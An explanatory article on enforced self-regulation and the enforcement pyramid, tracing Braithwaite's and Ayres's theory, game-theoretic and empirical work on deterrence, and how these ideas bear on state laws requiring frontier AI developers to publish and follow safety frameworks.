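# Enforced self-regulation and the enforcement pyramid in frontier AI law

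## What enforced self-regulation and the enforcement pyramid are

Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, a public agency makes them binding by ratifying them, and the state punishes breaches. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in 1982. In 1992, he and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres made it part of a broader theory, responsive regulation, under which a regulator tries persuasion first and matches its response to how a company behaves. The best-known part of that theory is the enforcement pyramid, which arranges the regulator's responses from persuasion at the base to the severest sanction at the top. It is drawn as a pyramid because the regulator uses persuasion far more often than the severest sanction.

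Braithwaite developed these ideas by studying drug factories, coal mines and nursing homes. They are now relevant to AI because the first laws on the most capable AI models also start from a document that the company writes about itself. California's governor signed the first of these laws, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and New York's governor signed the second, the RAISE Act, on December 19 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). By August 2026, three states had statutes of this kind, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). In Braithwaite's scheme, though, writing the document is only the first of several steps, and the later steps matter more.

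### Braithwaite's 1982 proposal

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, began with the problem that no government can afford enough inspectors to check every workplace and every set of books, while many companies already employ their own. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, a self-regulatory body for American brokers, inspected 45% of its members. The following year the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. At one Australian plant of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

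Company inspectors could also set traps that government inspectors had no legal power to set. One quality manager suspected that if a drug sample tested at 80% strength, his laboratory staff would assume the test was faulty and write down 100%. So he slipped in some weak samples to see whether anyone reported them.

These stories come from interviews, many of them confidential, and the strong compliance groups in them belonged to the more reputable drug companies. Braithwaite claimed that companies are often more capable than the state of policing themselves, but not necessarily more willing. A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing. When compliance is expensive and brings no return, management commonly ignores its own inspectors.

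His scheme keeps the company's inspectors and takes away management's freedom to ignore them:

1. The government compels each company to write a set of rules fitted to its own circumstances.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment at this stage.
3. The company sets up and pays for an independent compliance group, which monitors whether staff follow the rules and recommends discipline for those who do not. Government inspectors mostly audit this group, checking how independent and how tough it is, and make occasional spot checks of their own.
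4. If management overrules the group or leaves a violation uncorrected, the head of the group must report this to the agency. A compliance director who fails to report commits a crime.
5. The state prosecutes breaches of the ratified rules as it would breaches of any other law.

The fourth step is the unusual one. Braithwaite proposed keeping the group's routine reports private, because inspectors write less frankly when they expect a regulator to read their reports. That privacy would last only while management followed the group's advice. If management decided to continue a violation, the agency would be told, and prosecutors would learn which employees to call as witnesses. Braithwaite expected most managers to give in long before that point. His example was Kepone, a pesticide that earned Allied Chemical about $600,000 a year. Discharging it unlawfully into the James River cost the company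 almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and restitution, and the chief executive had not known what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite thought there was little doubt that a compliance director's threat to report would have stopped the discharges, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

The second step, ratification, would mean little without minimum standards, so Braithwaite wanted the legislature to set them and the agency to reject any company's rules that fell below them. For coal mines, he suggested, a statute could require the agency to run its approvals so as to halve deaths and injuries by a given year. Above the minimum, he did not want uniform standards, for a reason he took from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A company complies when compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of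 being caught. Tightening a standard raises the cost of compliance but leaves the expected penalty about the same, so the companies that comply do better while more companies choose not to comply. Past some point a stricter rule produces a worse result overall, and that point differs from company to company. An agency that ratifies rules one company at a time can, in theory, ask more of those that can comply cheaply.

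Corporate accounting was his worked example. Most countries required companies to publish "true and fair" accounts or to follow accepted standards. Prosecutors found such phrases nearly useless, since a defendant could always find an eminent accountant to call its practices acceptable. Detailed rules for everyone would not have helped much either, because no single set suits both a backyard business and a multinational, or both a bank and a manufacturer. Under enforced self-regulation, each company would write its own accounting rules, the agency would ratify them, and investors could read them. Any departure from those rules would by definition be an unacceptable practice, so the prosecutor could compare the accounts with the company's rules instead of arguing about what "fair" means.

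All of this depends on the company's rules being specific. If the ratified rules required only "true and fair" accounts, the prosecutor would still have to prove a breach of that vague standard.

Braithwaite also argued that enforced self-regulation could respond faster to new hazards. Suppose researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer. A general rule can take years because each affected industry objects to the draft. Under his scheme, every company would have to write a stricter rule at once, and the willing ones would be following theirs while the agency was still negotiating with the rest. The agency also wouldn't have to worry about precedent. It could let one drug company replace an old quality test with a better method without encouraging every competitor to drop the test without replacing it. One Australian drug executive had told Braithwaite, of faked research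 results, that "it's the job of the Health Department to find that out." Braithwaite thought that people would find it harder to disregard rules they wrote themselves.

He conceded that agencies would have to read thousands of sets of rules. He thought junior officials working from guidelines could handle the routine ones without costs running out of control, but said this was a guess. Because agencies and companies might make cosy local deals, he wanted some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust in a mine, to stay national and non-negotiable. He also accepted that businesses too small to support a compliance group would still need ordinary government inspection.

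Two of the concessions are more serious. First, companies would write their rules to escape the spirit of the law, and their lawyers would spend longer on the wording than any government employee could. Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer, except that companies evade every kind of rule and that complicated general rules are probably easier to evade than simple particular ones. Second, nobody can fully guarantee the compliance group's independence, which was the weakness that most worried readers of his drafts. Managers who cannot fire the inspectors can still cut their travel or move them to worse offices. Braithwaite answered that he had seen drug companies where the compliance staff regularly won their disputes, which shows that independence is possible but not how common it is.

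He left open how large the penalties should be and how the law should treat intent. States were already enforcing some privately written rules, and some agencies already required and monitored internal policing, but he knew of no working scheme that fully combined the two.

### The two pyramids

By the early 1990s, regulators and scholars had argued for years over whether companies obey the law only under threat or can be persuaded to comply. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argued that neither punishment nor persuasion works on its own. Business people care about both money and doing right, and the same person often puts money first at one moment and doing right at another. Companies that are thinking about profit will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mostly punishes insults the people who meant to comply, prompts the industry to organise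 its resistance, and wastes its budget. A very punitive mine inspectorate, for example, would spend more time in court than in mines.

The regulator therefore begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes the licence. It moves up only as far as the company's resistance makes necessary, and moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite offered these six levels as an example that might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but would not suit banking. They cared about the pyramid's shape, with many graded steps and most of the activity at the bottom.

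The pyramid has middle steps because a regulator whose only power is drastic often cannot use it. An agency that can only take a television station off the air will find this politically impossible for anything short of an extraordinary offence, and the station knows it. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrated the general problem with five offences of rising seriousness and only two available punishments. The two mildest offences go unpunished because the public would think either penalty excessive. The penalty for the gravest is too light, so a bold enough company may find the offence worthwhile. Adding sanctions below, between and above the existing ones closes these gaps. They also argued, partly from game theory, that more severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid keep more of the regulation at the bottom.

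That pyramid concerns a single company. Ayres and Braithwaite drew another for whole industries, and its levels are kinds of regulation:

| Level | Strategy | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Command regulation with nondiscretionary punishment | The state writes the rules and must punish breaches |
| Third | Command regulation with discretionary punishment | The state writes the rules and chooses when to punish |
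| Second | Enforced self-regulation | Each company writes rules, which the state ratifies and enforces |
| Base | Self-regulation | The industry looks after itself |

The state announces in advance that it prefers the base of the pyramid but will move up if the industry abuses the privilege. This gives industry associations a reason to discipline members whose behaviour could bring harsher regulation on the whole industry.

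Enforced self-regulation sits on the second level. Ayres and Braithwaite included it because they thought regulators had plenty of experience with the two ends and too few options in the middle. They did not present it as the best strategy for most circumstances. A company accepts it to avoid harsher rules that fit the company less well. The sanctions pyramid still applies within enforced self-regulation, because an agency that has ratified a company's rules needs a graded way to respond when the company breaks them.

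Voluntary self-regulation can look like enforced self-regulation from outside, because the company may have the same rulebook and compliance department. But the company can rewrite the rulebook without asking and overrule the department without telling anyone, and the state can't prosecute it for breaking the rules. Detailed government rules bind every company, but officials have to write them for all companies at once. Ayres and Braithwaite also distinguish their model from coregulation, in which an industry association writes common rules under government oversight. For example, Australian supermarkets negotiated a code on checkout scanners with the government and consumer groups, under which a customer charged the wrong price got the item free.

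Under the 1992 version, an agency could publish default rules and let companies propose their own as replacements, instead of compelling every company to write rules. It could deliberately make the defaults unattractive, so that powerful companies would have to propose and justify alternatives. The book also gave public interest groups a larger part in negotiating and monitoring the rules, an arrangement that Ayres and Braithwaite called tripartism.

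### The terms of frontier AI law

"Frontier" AI usually means the most capable AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition includes "could" because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested using the computing power spent on training as a first way to identify frontier models.

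A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Each law sets its own threshold, based on computing power, revenue or both. California requires developers with revenue of $500 million or more to write a detailed safety framework, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a case for regulating the company rather than the model, citing insurance and financial services, where American law has long supervised firms because their risky products change quickly.

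A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes their common structure, in which the company names levels of risk in advance and says which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches each one.

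The California law calls the harms that the framework must address "catastrophic risk". MultiState summarises the threshold roughly as an incident that injures 50 or more people or does $1 billion in damage.

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models may follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act recognises the code for this purpose, although the code is not part of the law itself, as *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies.

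### Why writers on AI policy reach for this model

The case for letting AI companies draft the rules is close to Braithwaite's for drug companies. AI companies understand their systems better than anyone in government does, and conventional regulation could not keep up; Model Republic gives these as the reasons early legislators built on the companies' own frameworks. Braithwaite had warned that regulations written in 1982 would tend to freeze methods of control at that year's state of the art. The problem is worse in AI because the product can change after its release. Anderljung and colleagues described how particular abilities appeared quite suddenly as developers trained larger models, and how users then got more out of finished models by telling them to reason step by step or connecting them to tools such as search engines. A detailed rule based on earlier tests may therefore miss what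 the same model can now do.

This argument is about who should write the rules, and is no reason to let companies enforce them alone. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed giving a supervisory authority the power to penalise developers, or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly complains that California's law holds companies to their own commitments without a systematic way to verify that they keep them.

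The argument from expertise also suggests a weakness in the model, because officials who know too little to write good rules for a frontier developer may also know too little to tell when the developer's draft is too lax. Judging a draft is easier than writing one, and an agency can compare several companies' drafts. But it still needs staff who understand the drafts, and Braithwaite's proposal relies heavily on ratification.

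Some writers on AI explicitly draw on this theory. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cites both Braithwaite's article and the 1992 book, but makes a different proposal, which they intend to go further than enforced self-regulation. As Hadfield and Clark describe it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from government-licensed private regulators, so the companies would not write their own rules. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) takes up a later variant, Julia Black and Robert Baldwin's "really responsive" regulation, which emphasizes the regulator's own learning through detecting breaches, trying out tools against them, and changing the tools that do not work.

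Other proposals resemble Braithwaite's but have different starting points. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, is the closest in structure. He starts with the frameworks that companies already write and enforce themselves, and asks how governments could make them binding. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by government certify developers, who would get protection from liability in return. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* bases its design on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. FINRA is the successor to the dealers' association whose inspection figures Braithwaite quoted in 1982. This design is closer to what the 1992 book calls coregulation, because an industry-wide body would set the standards.

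The pyramid in Lobel's *The AI Regulatory Pyramid* (2025) is different from Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, despite the similar name. Lobel classifies the tools governments can use to govern AI, from softer and more collaborative ones to harder and more adversarial ones. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid sets out what a regulator should try first with a particular company and what to do if that fails.

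## Why cooperation depends on a credible strongest sanction

Most companies never face the sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite thought it still determines much of what happens at the base, where the regulator only persuades. They took the game-theoretic part of their reasoning from the political scientist John Scholz.

### Scholz's enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, asked whether self-interest alone could explain why more companies don't exploit a lenient regulator. In his model, the company and the regulator each choose without knowing the other's choice. The company either complies or evades. The regulator either cooperates, by overlooking technical breaches and accepting cheaper methods, or punishes, by strictly enforcing every rule.

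Scholz based his figures loosely on two air pollution cases in California. In one, the company and the regulator agreed on a change in production that cut emissions further than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In the other, they fought in court, and the company installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz made up the other two outcomes to complete the table.

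| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | Company pays $2 million; emissions fall by 100 tons | Company pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| **Company evades** | Company pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Company pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

Cooperative companies fear the $4 million outcome, in which they pay for their own cleaner method and the regulator then insists on the scrubber as well.

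The company and the regulator face a prisoner's dilemma. Evading saves the company $1 million whether or not the regulator punishes, and punishing lets the regulator remove another 25 tons whether or not the company evades. If they meet only once, therefore, the company evades and the regulator punishes. This costs the company $3 million and removes 75 tons, although both would have preferred the outcome that costs $2 million and removes 100 tons.

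Repetition changes the result, provided the regulator follows a rule called tit-for-tat. It cooperates with every company at first, punishes any company that evaded in the previous round, and goes back to cooperating once the company complies. Evasion now has a price in the next round. Whether that price is high enough depends on how much the company cares about the next round, which Scholz wrote as *w*. A *w* of 1 would mean that the company values the next round as much as this one, and a *w* of 0 that it expects no next round. Complying is the company's best policy when

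*w* > the larger of (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*)

where *t* is the company's payoff from evading a cooperative regulator (−$1 million in the table), *r* its payoff when both cooperate (−$2 million), *p* its payoff when it evades and the regulator punishes (−$3 million), and *s* its payoff when it complies and the regulator punishes anyway (−$4 million). The first fraction compares the $1 million that a company gains from a single evasion with the $2 million it loses in the next round, when it complies again under a regulator that is still punishing. The second concerns a company that has already evaded and is deciding whether to come back. Both work out at 0.5.

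Scholz estimated *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on what such companies paid to raise capital. At that value, always complying costs a total of $10 million in today's money, compared with $13 million for always evading and about $11.7 million for alternating between the two. At a *w* of 0.4, always evading is cheaper, at $3.0 million compared with $3.3 million for always complying. A regulator that wants only to cut emissions, and has the payoffs in the table, must also value the future enough that its own *w* exceeds 0.5. Otherwise, it will do better by acting against companies that cooperate.

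Scholz also calculated what sanctions add. In another example, an evasive company facing strict enforcement expects to pay $1,000 in sanctions. Behaving well reduces that by $150, and lenient enforcement reduces it by a further $450. These sanctions lower the *w* needed for cooperation from 0.67 to 0.24. Raising the $1,000 to $5,000 without changing the two reductions would not lower *w* any further, because it would make every outcome worse by the same amount. The company responds to the difference between how the regulator treats it when it cooperates and when it doesn't. The strongest sanction matters because it limits that difference. A regulator that can take at most $1,000 from an evasive company can't spare a cooperative one more than $1,000.

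In the model, cooperation breaks down in several situations. If the regulator needs two years instead of one to find out what a company did, a *w* of 0.8 falls to 0.64. If it never finds out, the company has every reason to cheat. Companies close to bankruptcy care little about later rounds. Companies that expect sanctions to weaken will start evading before they do. A regulator that gets enough political support for being lenient will cooperate whatever the company does. In the pollution example, support worth 26 tons of emissions is enough, and the company then does best to evade every time.

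The model also assumes that the stakes are the same in every round, which may be wrong for a frontier developer. If releasing one AI system early could win a market for years, the gain from a single evasion might exceed any ordinary penalty imposed later.

### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite agreed with Scholz that tit-for-tat was the best policy, but they didn't think companies comply only because they have calculated that it is in their interest. They quoted Chester Bowles, who had run American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. This is one administrator's impression, but it explains why a sanction that hardly any companies suffer might still affect most of them.

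On their account, a severe sanction works best when nobody mentions it. They imagined a man called Smith filling in his tax return. He thinks of a way to cheat, then of trouble with the tax office, and drops the idea before working out his chances of getting caught. He still thinks of himself as an honest taxpayer. A month later an auditor finds an innocent mistake and threatens to punish him. Now Smith wants to beat the auditor and no longer wants to obey the law. If the auditor had treated him as a responsible citizen who misread a rule, he would probably have apologised and paid.

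Ayres and Braithwaite called a regulator that has great power but keeps it in the background a "benign big gun". The idea came from Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one group of which had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, and drug regulators could keep a product off the market after a company had spent a fortune developing it. Observers described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

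An Australian study lay behind the claim that severe sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid keep more of the regulation at the bottom. If a legislature removes those sanctions, the argument goes, self-regulation and persuasion become less likely to work. The evidence for this is thin. The study found that agencies with great powers tended to use gentle methods, but it couldn't measure whether they achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its powers may not need to, or it may have given in to the industry.

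A large sanction is not enough by itself, because a regulator with no milder one often can't use it. Ayres and Braithwaite found the same pattern in criminal justice. Where the sentence for rape is death, juries that think the penalty excessive won't convict, and where drunk drivers face mandatory prison, many police officers decline to arrest them. They also compared the regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces, which may be easier to coerce than one that can respond in smaller steps.

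The middle steps can also discourage delay. Companies often gain by stalling, since negotiation postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions. A regulator can cancel out this gain by raising the penalty or inspecting more often each time the company stalls. Middle steps can also be cheap if the company helps to carry them out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay independent lawyers to report publicly on the companies' misconduct. Companies agree to such arrangements because they would face worse sanctions if they refused.

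Intermediate sanctions also cause problems when there is no severe sanction above them. Ayres and Braithwaite's example was OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, which in their view kept issuing tiny fines with no serious penalty behind them. The fines annoyed companies enough to spoil cooperation but were too small to deter anyone.

Some regulators with weak sanctions bluff. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors in the early 1980s, who could threaten only prosecutions that ended in trivial fines. They stressed the humiliation of appearing in court instead, and tried to make every case look as if it would end badly unless the company complied. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined company could expose it.

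A threat may also lose credibility if the regulator never carries it out. Shimshack and Ward (2002), who studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, suggest that a regulator can become more credible to all companies by making an example of one. Dilmé and Garrett (2017) point out in *Residual Deterrence* that well-publicised enforcement successes have reduced offending only temporarily, so the regulator may need to set new examples. A regulator with a handful of frontier developers has far fewer chances to do this than one supervising thousands of companies, and each case would be against a company that it has to keep working with.

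### How large the penalty has to be

For a company that is only calculating, economists have a simple condition. A penalty deters a breach if

probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a safety test that its framework promises, and has a 50% chance of being punished. To deter it, the penalty has to be more than $200 million. A 50% chance is fairly generous, because the state must discover the breach, decide to bring a case and win it. If each of those steps has an 80% chance, the overall chance is about 51%.

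Now suppose that the law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, as California's does. The expected penalty for one violation is then $500,000, or half a percent of the gain. Better detection wouldn't be enough, since even certain punishment would cost the developer only $1 million. The penalty would deter the developer only if a court could count about 200 separate violations. A court might be able to do that if each day or each user counted separately, but not if the skipped test counts as a single violation.

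The same arithmetic shows why a drastic sanction can deter less than a moderate one. Suppose a shutdown order would cost the developer $10 billion, but the developer sees only a 0.5% chance that the regulator would dare to issue it. The expected cost is $50 million, which is less than the gain from the breach. A $300 million fine with a 50% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $150 million and would deter the breach.

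Even without a legal cap, fines have a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Raising a fine beyond the company's wealth adds no deterrence. The American law professor John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is 8%, a fine would have to be at least $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company can pay. If the chance is below 10%, no fine can deter it. The threat of prison might still deter an individual in that position, but a company can't be imprisoned.

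Whether companies fall into the trap depends on how often they get caught, and Coffee thought most corporate crime was easy to hide. Price-fixing tends to come out because it involves many companies, but a safety violation can stay inside one company, and the people it endangers may never know. Staff can also tell themselves that the violation was a matter of judgement, so they don't feel they are taking a risk. Coffee thought some crimes could realistically bring in $10 million or more with less than a 10% chance of punishment. The necessary fine would then be over $100 million, which few companies in 1981 could have paid. Judges also had reason to avoid large fines, because these hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

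A legal cap can also keep fines below the level needed to deter a company. In Coffee's trap, the company is too poor to pay a deterrent fine, so the problem is worst for small companies and raising the maximum fine won't help. Under a cap, the company may be able to pay a deterrent fine, but the law doesn't allow one. This problem is most serious with large companies, and a legislature can fix it by raising the cap or tying it to revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would find a $200 million fine very hard to pay, but for one with revenue of $50 billion, the same fine would be 0.4% of a year's revenue.

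Coffee proposed pursuing executives as well as the company, and considering sanctions that prevent further offences. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly wrote that when a breach is too lucrative to deter, the regulator should instead take away the company's ability to commit it, as a last resort by revoking its licence. An order to stop selling a product cuts the gain from the breach. But the order has to come before the company has made most of that gain, and for some AI risks it would have to come before the harm.

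### How small penalties can still work

Companies often comply with environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. Comparing the expected fine with the cost of complying doesn't explain this. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation, and *The Harrington Paradox Squared* notes that his result has become known as the "Harrington paradox". In his model, the regulator sorts companies into two groups by their past record and treats one group more strictly. A company in the strict group may comply to get out of it, even if complying costs more than the fine it expects.

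Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea in a laboratory. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per round and the groups worked as follows:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| After an inspection | Violators move to the strict group | Compliant companies have a 90% chance of moving to the lenient group |

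In the strict group the expected fine is 150, so a company looking only at the current round would rather violate than pay 200 to comply. But violating keeps it in the strict group, where it will pay an average of 150 every round. If it complies, it will probably soon return to the lenient group, where violating costs an average of 10. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, complying only while in the strict group costs about 880 in total, compared with 1,500 for never complying.

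Economists call this effect leverage. It depends on forgiveness, which Scholz's regulator also had to offer. If the chance of release after a clean inspection falls from 90% to 10%, complying is no longer worth it, because the company would pay 200 per round for too long.

This produces only partial compliance. A company in the example complies while it is in the strict group and violates the rules while it is in the lenient one. Over the long run it would spend about 31% of its time in the strict group, so it would be in violation more than two-thirds of the time. Partial compliance could still be worthwhile for emissions that add up over a year, but it is much less reassuring where a single violation could cause a disaster.

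People in the laboratory behaved roughly as the model predicts, though the difference between the groups was smaller. The participants were 114 students at Purdue University, playing for about $13 each. In the version above, the model predicts that they would always violate in the lenient group and always comply in the strict one. Cason and Gangadharan found that they complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one. Real regulators have also used similar schemes. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, in which a mill caught in violation faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters, and another of Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections slightly deterred later violations.

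Two papers question how far the model explains compliance in practice. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that the result relies heavily on the assumptions that all companies are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and may not hold without them. *Regulatory Dealing* instead attributes the paradox to the regulator overlooking some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. This requires the regulator to have several things to bargain over, and an agency enforcing one short AI statute may not.

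Harrington's scheme also needs inspections in both groups. Without them, the regulator can't tell which companies to move, and the strict group has nothing that companies would want to escape. Treatment must be noticeably worse in the strict group than in the lenient one, and the regulator needs the legal power to treat a company differently because of its record. The stricter treatment could extend beyond the place where the violation happened. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studies a system in Texas in which a violation at one plant can bring more enforcement at the owner's other plants. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be closer inspection of all its models after a breach involving one.

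Leverage can also increase a penalty's deterrent effect only so much. In the laboratory example, a company in the strict group would comply at a cost of up to about 350, a little over twice the expected fine. At 375, the highest cost in the experiment, its best policy was never to comply. Good behavior spares the company a series of future fines, which isn't worth much if the law keeps each fine small. Moving a developer to a stricter group might make up for a penalty half as large as it should be. It wouldn't make up for a $1 million cap on a breach worth $100 million, unless the stricter treatment brought heavier burdens than fines, such as inspectors on site or delays to new models.

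Bad publicity is a possible substitute, since no statute caps what it costs a company. If news of the skipped test cost the developer $200 million in lost customers, the breach would no longer pay, however small the fine. Coffee thought that companies care less about disgrace than individuals do. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on interviews by Braithwaite and Brent Fisse at large companies that had been through scandals. The executives cared deeply about their own and their company's reputation, even though serious financial damage was uncommon. That suggests publicity can influence managers even when the company loses little money, but it also means that a regulator can't count on it to cost any particular amount. Publicity also works only when someone outside the company learns of the breach.

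## How the approach has worked in other industries

Regulators in many fields have adopted responsive regulation. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Mary Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite, 2015) lists agencies that oversee food, mines, gene technology, taxes and child protection, among others. It draws on the agencies' own websites and documents, and doesn't judge whether the approach succeeded. Much less research has evaluated the approach. Jeroen van der Heijden's review of the academic literature included 65 articles, of which only 30 contained direct observations of how the approach performed, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (1)* (2020).

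### Nursing homes

In the 1980s, scandals revealed Australian nursing homes where residents lay for hours in urine-soaked sheets, some with bedsores the size of a fist. The federal government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987 and sent teams to inspect every home against them. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai used these inspections to test whether deterrence depends on the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity.

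*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) reports on interviews with the directors of 410 nursing homes. Each director estimated the chance that the government would find out about each of six continuing breaches, the chance that it would then impose each of five sanctions, and how much each sanction would hurt. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. Braithwaite and Makkai combined these estimates into one measure of the expected harm from sanctions and compared it with the home's score on the 31 standards.

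Braithwaite and Makkai chose a setting that should have suited deterrence theory. The nursing homes had about 40 employees on average, and most directors had the final say on important decisions. Even so, neither the likelihood nor the severity of the sanctions directors expected made a reliable difference to compliance. The one partial exception was the expected chance of detection by state governments, which had overlapping powers, but that effect disappeared once the model included every sanction. Braithwaite and Makkai tried eight ways of rescuing the theory, such as looking only at the 64 directors who owned their homes, or at those who didn't believe in the standards, but none worked.

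This is strong evidence against assuming that managers decide whether to comply by weighing the expected penalties against the gains, but weaker evidence against having a strong sanction at the top of the pyramid. All the directors faced the same federal sanctions, and on average they estimated a 42% chance of losing all federal funding if a violation was detected, so comparing them can't show what they would have done under a regulator with no sanctions. Homes in South Australia, the only one of the four states studied with no enforcement of its own, complied much less than homes in the other three, but Braithwaite and Makkai couldn't be sure that inspectors in different states rated compliance the same way.

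A follow-up study, *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), partially confirmed that homes complied better when their directors thought detection was likely. Threats of sanctions improved compliance among less emotional managers and worsened it among more emotional ones, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's story of the taxpayer and the auditor. Managers' feelings of guilt also predicted later compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite warned that it would be folly to conclude that regulation could work without threats.

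The inspectors' manner mattered too. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), by the same researchers, sorted inspection teams by their attitude to breaches. Compliance rose after visits from teams that believed in expressing disapproval while still treating the home as capable of reform. It fell by about the same amount after visits from teams that treated offenders as bad people. The results for merely tolerant teams were in between. Disapproval had no effect where the team and the home did not depend on each other. *Trust and Compliance* (1994) reported that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors trusted them. But inspectors were more distrustful of homes that seemed likely to get worse, so some of that link may reflect the effect of the homes' prospects on trust.

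### Companies under the Australian competition regulator

The nursing home studies tested deterrence and the inspectors' manner, but not whether regulators actually move up and down the pyramid. Nielsen and Parker (2009) examined this in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* by surveying large businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Of the 2,321 companies surveyed, 999 replied.

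Nielsen and Parker measured how companies perceived the regulator's reactions and their own over the course of an investigation. They tested both tit-for-tat and a restorative version of the theory, in which the regulator treats the company with respect and tries to get the harm repaired.

The survey found little evidence that regulators had used tit-for-tat. Where they had, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed companies' behaviour, but not their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes and none on behaviour. These results give some support to each half of the theory, but they are a limited test of it because tit-for-tat, its central mechanism, was rarely used.

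One reason may be that most companies would rarely have experienced even one round of Scholz's repeated game with the ACCC. In the 2003–04 financial year, the ACCC received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court, according to one of its commissioners, quoted in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006). The agency mostly waited for complaints and couldn't impose fines itself.

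The same survey gives more support to the idea of the "benign big gun". In *The Fels Effect* (2011), Parker and Nielsen grouped 898 of the companies by their opinion of the ACCC. About 46% saw it as threatening and rather unfair, 35% as unthreatening, and 19% as both strong and fair. The companies that saw it as strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. Seeing the ACCC as a threat had some effect on how companies managed compliance, but not on their attitudes. However, Parker and Nielsen thought that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator, and all the data were self-reported.

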